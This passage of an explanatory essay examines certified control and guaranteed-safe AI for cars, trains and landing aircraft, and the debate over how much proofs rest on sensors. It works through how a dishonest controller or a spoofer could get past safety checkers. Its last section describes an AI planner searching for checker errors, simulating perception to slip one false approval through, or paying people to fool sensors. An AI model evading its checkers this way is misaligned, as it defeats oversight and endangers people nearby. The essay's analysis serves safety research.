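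On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several errors in lane detection, all of which openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds. Each certificate was about 45 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.18 s on a laptop, longer than the control cycle in the braking example.

The checker also rejected correct lines when other cars hid them or the paint had faded. Chow and colleagues consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one, because a lane line is a social convention and not a physical obstacle. The controller supplies the matrix, so a malicious controller could choose a matrix that makes two unrelated lines in the image look like the edges of a lane.

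Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. Chow and colleagues therefore added lidar points to the certificate, and the checker tested whether the points on each line were close to the ground. When the researchers taped one line to the floor and the other to a raised platform, the lines looked plausible in the camera image, but the checker rejected them.

However, the controller calculated where the ground was, and the checker had to trust the result. If a line on a barrier is 50 cm above the road and the other line is 3.7 m away on the ground, a plane tilted by about 8 degrees passes through both. If the controller reported this plane as the ground, the checker would accept the false line.

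Jackson and colleagues tested signatures with camera images. Their checker stopped the car unless it received a valid certificate with an image less than 0.8 s old. It detected four malicious controllers, which proposed false lines, altered the image or timestamp, sent old images, or sent nothing. In place of a camera, a program stamped randomly chosen dashcam pictures with the current time and signed them. The signature and timestamp checks could not have distinguished these pictures from a live view.

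### Train signs

Railway signs suit this approach better than pedestrians because they have a standard shape. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, studied three German shunting signs. One means stop and the other two allow a train to pass. All three show two half-discs and differ only in their angle, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

A neural network finds a sign and puts the image, the sign's location and its supposed type into the certificate. The checker looks for two separate shapes of similar size and angle, then tests whether the angle matches the type. The table shows the results for three sizes of network.

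| Network | False detections without checker | With checker | Correct detections without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The checker removed nearly all false detections but also 10–15% of the correct ones. It took about 0.7 ms per certificate. Roßbach and Leuschel generated the 28,283 test images by pasting altered copies of a few sign pictures onto railway scenes, so performance on real tracks may differ. They have not yet formally verified the checker.

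The checker can reject a sign that the network reports, but it cannot find one that the network missed. This is safe if the train moves only after a certified signal to proceed. If the train moves by default and stops only when a stop sign is detected, a missed or wrongly rejected stop sign is dangerous.

### A separate obstacle detector

Jackson and colleagues doubted that a checker with its own perception could be simple enough to verify and still avoid unnecessary braking. Bansal, Kim and colleagues tried this in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) with an older lidar algorithm that does not use a neural network. They analysed how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground. It compares successive lidar points from the ground upwards and reports an obstacle where the slope between them changes sharply.

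The researchers derived a guarantee from this geometry that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The guarantee does not require the algorithm to identify the obstacle.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use this algorithm to watch over ordinary self-driving software. If the algorithm detects an obstacle in the car's path that the software has missed, the car brakes. The car must be able to stop within the distance D at which detection is certain, which limits its speed to

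v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Here a is the braking deceleration and L is the processing delay. In the simulation, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 s, and the speed limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). That limit corresponds to a distance D of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. A better lidar would raise the limit.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected these too. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces. In simulations where the driving software missed an obstacle, cars below the speed limit were as successful at avoiding collisions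 as cars that braked from the start.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also assumes that every solid obstacle in range produces an echo, and Bansal and colleagues exclude lidar spoofing.

In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later adapted the system to an air taxi and tried to make it less cautious. Their version continuously estimates how hard the aircraft can brake instead of always assuming the worst. In simulation, this shortened a landing from 100 m by 34.2%, with no collisions. But a sudden disturbance can reduce the available braking while the aircraft is already descending too fast to stop in time.

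Unnecessary braking was a problem in simulation. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car passing an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. With Perception Simplex, the car completed the route in only one of ten runs because it braked for the obstacle. It completed seven of ten when the safety system could use the neural network's lane lines to recognise that the obstacle was in another lane. This version assumes that the lane lines are correct, and if they are wrong, the safety system may treat an obstacle in the car's own lane as less urgent and only release the accelerator.

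### What a dishonest controller can still do

Jackson and colleagues write that the readings in a certificate "cannot be faked" because the sensors sign them and the controller only selects them. A signature prevents the controller from changing a measured distance of 20 m to 40 m, but the lidar certificate leaves two other opportunities for deception.

The controller could reuse old points. If a pedestrian has just stepped into the road, the controller could fill the gap with signed points from a scan taken a second earlier, when the road was clear. The lidar certificate has no timestamps, so a secure version would need to add them to the signed data, as Jackson and colleagues did for images.

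The certificate also contains the stopping distance, the edges of the lane and the largest gaps allowed. A malicious controller could enter a stopping distance of 1 m or allow gaps as wide as the lane. The checker must therefore get these values from a source the controller cannot influence.

### When an attacker removes echoes

Someone outside the car can corrupt the lidar's measurements before it signs them, as the laser attacks on real lidars show. Suppose a pedestrian 50 cm wide stands 20 m ahead, and an attacker makes the lidar discard every echo from the pedestrian. The missing beams leave a gap of 50 × 27/20 = 67.5 cm at the imaginary wall. This exceeds the 20 cm limit, so the checker rejects the command even though the perception system detects no pedestrian.

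Perception Simplex offers less protection here. Its detector identifies an obstacle from the points on it, so it misses the obstacle if the attacker has removed all of those points.

The stricter rule in Certified Control can stop a car on an empty road. Suppose the lidar is 1.8 m above a flat road, and one of its beams is 1.5 m high after 27 m. The beam would reach the road after 162 m, so a lidar with a range of 100 m would record no echo, and the checker would have no evidence that this direction is clear. Treating missing echoes as free space would prevent these stops, but an attacker could then hide a pedestrian by removing echoes.

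If the attacker scatters the pedestrian's points at random distances up to 150 m instead of removing them, about 18% appear closer than 27 m. The controller may discard these as snow and use the rest, because a false distance does not change a beam's direction.

Suppose each row has seven beams on the pedestrian, and the density limit allows one missing point but not two next to each other. One row passes about 84% of the time, and all three rows pass about 59% of the time. A snow filter might discard all the scattered points because they are isolated, but the checker is supposed to be safe with any controller.

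### When an attacker adds distant echoes

A more precise attacker can replace the pedestrian's echoes with later pulses, so the lidar measures and signs a distance of 40 m instead of 20 m. The points lie in the right directions and beyond the stopping distance, so they pass all three tests. The checker then approves the command to drive on, although the pedestrian is 20 m away.

The attacker doesn't need to create a convincing object, since any distance beyond 27 m is enough. If the lidar records distances up to 150 m, the pulse can arrive at any time in an 820-nanosecond window. Random pulse timing therefore hinders this attack less than it hinders creating a phantom car. Pulse fingerprints could still help the lidar reject the false echoes.

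The proof by Jackson and colleagues shows that an obstacle in the path would make one of the distances in the certificate incorrect. It does not cover this attack because it assumes that the lidar's distances are correct. Glass can violate the same assumption without an attacker, because a beam may pass through it and reflect off a wall behind it.

Both papers on Certified Control say that the sensors remain in the trusted base. The statement that readings "cannot be faked" therefore means that the controller cannot fake them, though someone at the roadside with a laser still could. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the checker could also read a sensor of its own. If that sensor were a radar, an attacker using a laser to hide a pedestrian would have to deceive the radar too.

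## Does the gap defeat guaranteed-safe AI for physical action?

Every design so far, including the certificates of Jackson and colleagues, leaves at least one sensor in the trusted base. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept that their proofs rest on facts they cannot prove, but they disagree with critics about how much such proofs are worth. The value of a proof depends on the kind of fact the machine relies on.

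### What the proposals promise

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an adversary can easily manufacture or manipulate evidence, and that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof". A distance reading is evidence, so it does not meet this standard. They also use a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. Nobody can prove mathematically that the gap ahead of a car is 30 m, and an attacker can make that premise false with a late echo. Their argument therefore implies that a proof about a physical action is only as strong as the "provably valid sensors" that they list as an open problem.

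*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires less, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among its co-authors. Its guarantees hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier checks that the system meets a safety specification within that model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

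"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 (no world model) to Level 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). It suggests that designers might model sensors at Level 5 and accept weaker models of social behaviour. For a radar, a Level 5 statement could perhaps guarantee that the signal processing outputs 30 m if an echo arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse, but it could not guarantee that an obstacle is 30 m away, because in some possible worlds the echo comes from an attacker's transmitter.

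The laws of physics do not supply the present state either. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect physical model leaves out initial conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They would infer these facts from data, treating conservatively both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on).

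### One error in a million steps

Another footnote shows how an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps. The system is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the checker takes ten steps per second, the lower limit is 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps) and 42% after 24 hours. Keeping it at 99.9% for a day would require an ε of about one in a billion. These are lower limits because many errors do no harm.

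Errors also tend to come in runs, especially in successive video frames. If the same number of false steps occurred in runs of 20, there would be a twentieth as many incidents, and the chance of an hour without one would rise to 99.8%. But each incident would last two seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel 40 m without a correct reading.

The calculation doesn't hold under attack, because ε describes how often errors occur when nobody is causing them deliberately. Someone who can spoof the radar at will can make the premise false when that would do the most damage, and the probability of an error at that step is then close to 1. An attack on a signal used by a whole fleet of 10,000 cars could also deceive all of them at once. Without an attack, and with ε at one in a million, the premise would be false at least once in about 350 of those cars in any given hour, at scattered times.

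The probability of an attack is hard to include in ε because it changes with the attacker's motives and the success of earlier attacks. The alternative is to treat the attack as Knightian uncertainty and prove safety for everything the attacker could do. This works when the attacker's power is tightly limited. But if an attacker can shift a satellite receiver's reported position by 4,000 km, for example, the set of possible states becomes too large to prove any useful command safe.

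### Incomplete knowledge of the present

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the most detailed critiques, Andrew Dickson considers initial conditions a serious obstacle. A prover would need detailed and complete data about the relevant parts of the world, and he expects such data to be unavailable for most serious AI threats. He also cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would run as designed but had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely.

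Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. If we only need to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, the model doesn't have to specify the exact temperature. She calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning the model allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. Only exact predictions require complete initial conditions.

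Ammann is right about the principle, as the braking example shows. The checker does not need the exact gap if it has a guarantee that the gap is at least 28 m. But that lower limit must be true, and it is also a fact about the present. Her reply therefore replaces the need for complete data with the need for a correct bound. Engineers can measure such a bound for a working radar, but for a neural network that detects pedestrians in the rain, they have so far found mainly guarantees that hold on average and proofs about simplified images.

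One of Ammann's examples has the same weakness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified error bound. Ammann suggests that a monitor could compare the real ball with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if they diverge. This precaution is sensible, but it takes effect only after the model has been wrong.

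### Is a proof about DNA feasible?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a world model moves the problem without solving it. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and says he likes formal verification, but he still needs convincing that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

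His main example is the proposal that DNA synthesisers should run only with a proof of safety. Biologists do not know what all human DNA does, so he thinks proving that a new sequence is harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark had a much narrower rule in mind. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them, and the synthesiser would make only signed sequences. The proof would then show only that the machine cannot make an unsigned sequence. To stop the owner from bypassing the rule, the hardware would detect tampering and erase its keys, as some of Sandia's devices do.

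This is a good answer for the synthesiser, but it gives up part of the original claim. *Provably safe systems* describes biochemical design software that would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and a list cannot prove that. Dalrymple and colleagues also keep a more ambitious version, in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Their world model for this version describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

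Ammann suggests a compromise between a list and a simulation of the whole body. To show that a virus cannot infect a person, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair would let the virus in. This cautious check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also requires a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable model of how they bind. Ammann accepts that the wider system she has in mind is too hard for current methods.

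Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to doubts about feasibility. They argue that the AI systems people fear most are ones that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which an AI could do only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. But the planner can choose situations it understands well, while a safety checker has to be right in every situation the planner chooses.

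Progress in writing proofs does not settle this dispute, because better provers make certificates easier to produce without making a radar harder to spoof. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of AI systems at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language.

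### Safe driving if the sensors work

David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* offers cars as a test case for critics who think proofs are useless in the physical world. It divides the problem into three parts. Engineers verify the basic software, as they have done for small operating-system kernels. They prove that the car follows a formal definition of safe driving. They rely on known failure rates, error detection and redundancy for the sensors, rather than a proof. An unverified neural network can still do the driving if simple, verified code blocks any output that breaks the rules.

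For the definition of safe driving, Manheim relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted to establish the minimum requirements that every self-driving car must meet and a way to verify them. The rule for following another vehicle shows how RSS works. The car must be able to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap is

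vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most B.

If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of 29.4 m. If the vehicle ahead is really travelling at 18 m/s, it can stop in a shorter distance and the car needs 34.1 m. A 2 m/s error in one measured speed is therefore enough to make a 30 m gap unsafe, even though the rule and its proof are correct.

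Manheim first wrote that if all cars obey such rules, they will have accidents only if their sensors are incorrect. After readers disputed this, he amended the sentence to exclude pedestrians who jump into the road away from a crossing, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. He also changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents.

The change is larger than it looks, because a car can obey every rule and still hit a child who runs out from between parked cars. Manheim considers obeying the rules the right standard because no driver can guarantee that nobody will crash into them. His argument has merit for ordinary traffic, but the standard is less reassuring if the planner may be hostile, since a driver can follow every rule and still deliberately put other people in positions where their mistakes cause crashes.

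Manheim calls estimating sensor reliability a solved problem, except when sensors are attacked. That is too optimistic for perception networks, whose error rates can vary greatly with lighting, and for sensors that a single cause can disable together. But he clearly separates the part of the argument that is proved from the part that is statistical.

He treats attacks as a matter for the law. We do not blame a human driver for failing to stop where someone has removed the stop sign, and a person who deceives a car to kill its passenger can be charged with attempted murder. The threat of prosecution may deter most people, but Tegmark and Omohundro want protection from a superintelligent adversary, which no court can punish.

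### Situations that nobody foresaw

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that anyone can prove safety in an open world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him as saying that such a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know. A designer can widen a state set to allow for fog or a dirty lens, but it is harder to allow for an object or event that the designer never thought of, such as a lorry carrying large mirrors.

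Ammann replies that designers can specify safety separately for each setting and keep a simpler controller in reserve. In one such design, the checker only has to show that the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety after the next step or two, not that a powerful but unverified controller will always behave safely. This makes the proof much shorter, but the checker must still know the machine's present state to tell whether the backup could succeed.

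She also limits the claim to fields that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. She thinks the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do. Events on a city street constantly depend on what individual people do, so she and Dietterich may not disagree much about that setting.

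### ARIA's change of course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. Dalrymple designed it in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

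ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead extend its tools for modelling and proof. Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

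The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. Energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. This order makes sense given the sensor problem, because a proof about software can often take all its premises from inside the computer.

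The plan still includes a monitor to guard against false premises. While the system runs, the monitor would check whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model and report anomalies that may affect safety. For automated physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together. Such a monitor can detect sudden jumps and contradictions between sensors but, like the other consistency checks, would miss a constant offset.

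A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee holds only while the model does, and the monitor looks for signs that the model no longer holds. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proof work, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. However, none of the programme's technical areas is specifically about sensors, and the programme ends in late 2027.

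### Where the premise comes from

The critics tend to discuss unknown viruses and busy streets, while the supporters often have simpler machines in mind. The table compares three kinds of premise.

| | Inside the device | Controlled workspace | Open street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a premise | This DNA sequence has a valid signature | Nobody is inside the robot's cell | The next 27 m of road are clear |
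| How the checker knows | It reads its own memory | Light barriers and door switches | Cameras, lidar or radar, often with a neural network |
| Who could make it false | Someone who opens the device or steals a signing key | Someone with access to the cell | Anyone near the road |
| What happens after a refusal | The machine does not start | The robot stops | The car brakes, which may cause a crash |

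A synthesiser receives its sequence as a string of letters, so the checker needs no camera or radar to examine exactly what the machine is about to make. The trusted base still includes physical parts, since the machine has to build the sequence that the checker read and the case has to detect intruders. Tamper sensors can fail too, and the team at Los Alamos defeated every seal it examined. But these sensors monitor a small space that the designer chose, and they only have to detect a change. The rule also does not control what people do with permitted DNA after it leaves the machine.

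Some of the proposed controls on AI chips are equally well placed. *Provably safe systems* describes a chip that runs only while it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which it can check by calculation alone. A regulator could stop the chip by withholding them. A rule that the chip may work only in certain countries is much harder to enforce, because the chip cannot establish its location by calculation alone. Dalrymple and colleagues mention both kinds of control among the partial successes that may be possible quickly, but the evidence from satellite spoofing and stolen keys favours the tokens.

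In a controlled workspace, the designer can arrange the space to suit the sensors. Suppose a robot arm stands 2 m behind a light barrier and needs 0.5 s to stop. A person who walks through the barrier at 1.6 m/s takes 1.25 s to reach the arm, which has stopped well before then. Lamp failure and dust on the receiver are safe faults, because the barrier signals an interruption and the robot stops unnecessarily. Someone could still hold a second lamp in front of the receiver and walk in, but a locked door and a list of who has a key reduce that risk.

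Power grids and water plants fall between the workspace and the street. Their operators control the equipment and know the physics well, but the sensors are spread over a large area and stopping is not always safe. ARIA's supply-chain project is further from physical action. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the project's team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. A false stock figure could still lead to a bad decision, but people usually have time to check the stock by hand.

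On an open street, the checker must establish that something is absent several times a second, in all weather and among strangers. Using different kinds of sensors and requiring positive evidence of free space help a great deal. These measures support a claim such as "the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of this size if the lidar's distances are correct and the brakes work". That claim is useful, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that a drone or car cannot hurt anyone.

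### Are unproved assumptions better when someone writes them down?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Testing relies on hidden assumptions. Anyone who concludes that a self-driving car is safe because it has covered a million miles without trouble assumes that other drivers will keep behaving the same way, but they may become more aggressive once they learn that such cars always give way.

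Once an assumption is written down, engineers can measure how well it holds, a monitor can check it during operation, and a regulator can reject it. If the autothrottle on flight 1951 had come with the written premise "the left altimeter is correct whenever its data is labelled normal", an inspector could have seen that it was false from the 148 false heights the aircraft had recorded, without needing a better proof.

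However, the benefit depends on someone checking whether the assumptions hold, and pilots had reported only a few of those false heights. A list of assumptions can also omit the one that matters, and buyers who see the word "guaranteed" may not read the list. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about over-claiming is therefore fair. A label such as "safe if the listed assumptions hold" would be less attractive in marketing, but buyers could see from it that the assumptions are part of the result.

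### An AI that chooses what its sensors see

The safety calculations above treat the planner and the sensors as separate, but a planner that moves a machine also determines where its sensors go. It can approach a crossing from behind a parked van, or drive towards a low sun that blinds the camera. A checker that requires evidence of free space will not approve either move. The danger is in places where the sensors give a clear but wrong reading, such as in front of a glass door.

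A planner can end up in such places without intending to deceive. Suppose the perception system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a blocked path as clear on each attempt, and the errors are independent. A planner that makes one attempt will almost certainly be refused, but one that makes 1,000 slightly different attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false approval. The planner is in effect searching for the system's errors, even though the error rate stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related problem in AI training, where a system that learns from human feedback may take control of the feedback instead of doing what people want.

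A more capable AI could also act outside the machine. If it can send messages or spend money, it could pay someone to put up a mirror, and it would then be in the position of the roadside attacker. Signed sensor data would not help here either.

Ammann proposes limiting how much an AI can choose. If the AI must also prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can either give that solution or decline, which is a one-bit choice. This is a strong restriction when the AI produces a single design that people use once. But an AI that sends a car ten commands per second would still make 36,000 such choices in an hour, and each can affect what the sensors measure next.

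The published tests provide little evidence about this risk, because the malicious controllers that Jackson and colleagues tried used fixed tricks, such as sending old images, and did not search for weaknesses in the checker. Straightforward defences include giving the checker a sensor that the planner cannot aim, and having the machine stop and call a person after a certain number of refusals. With a limit of ten attempts, the chance of a false approval in the example falls from 63% to 1%. But the limit applies only to attempts that reach the checker, so an AI with a good enough simulation of the perception system could search in the simulation first and then make a single real attempt.
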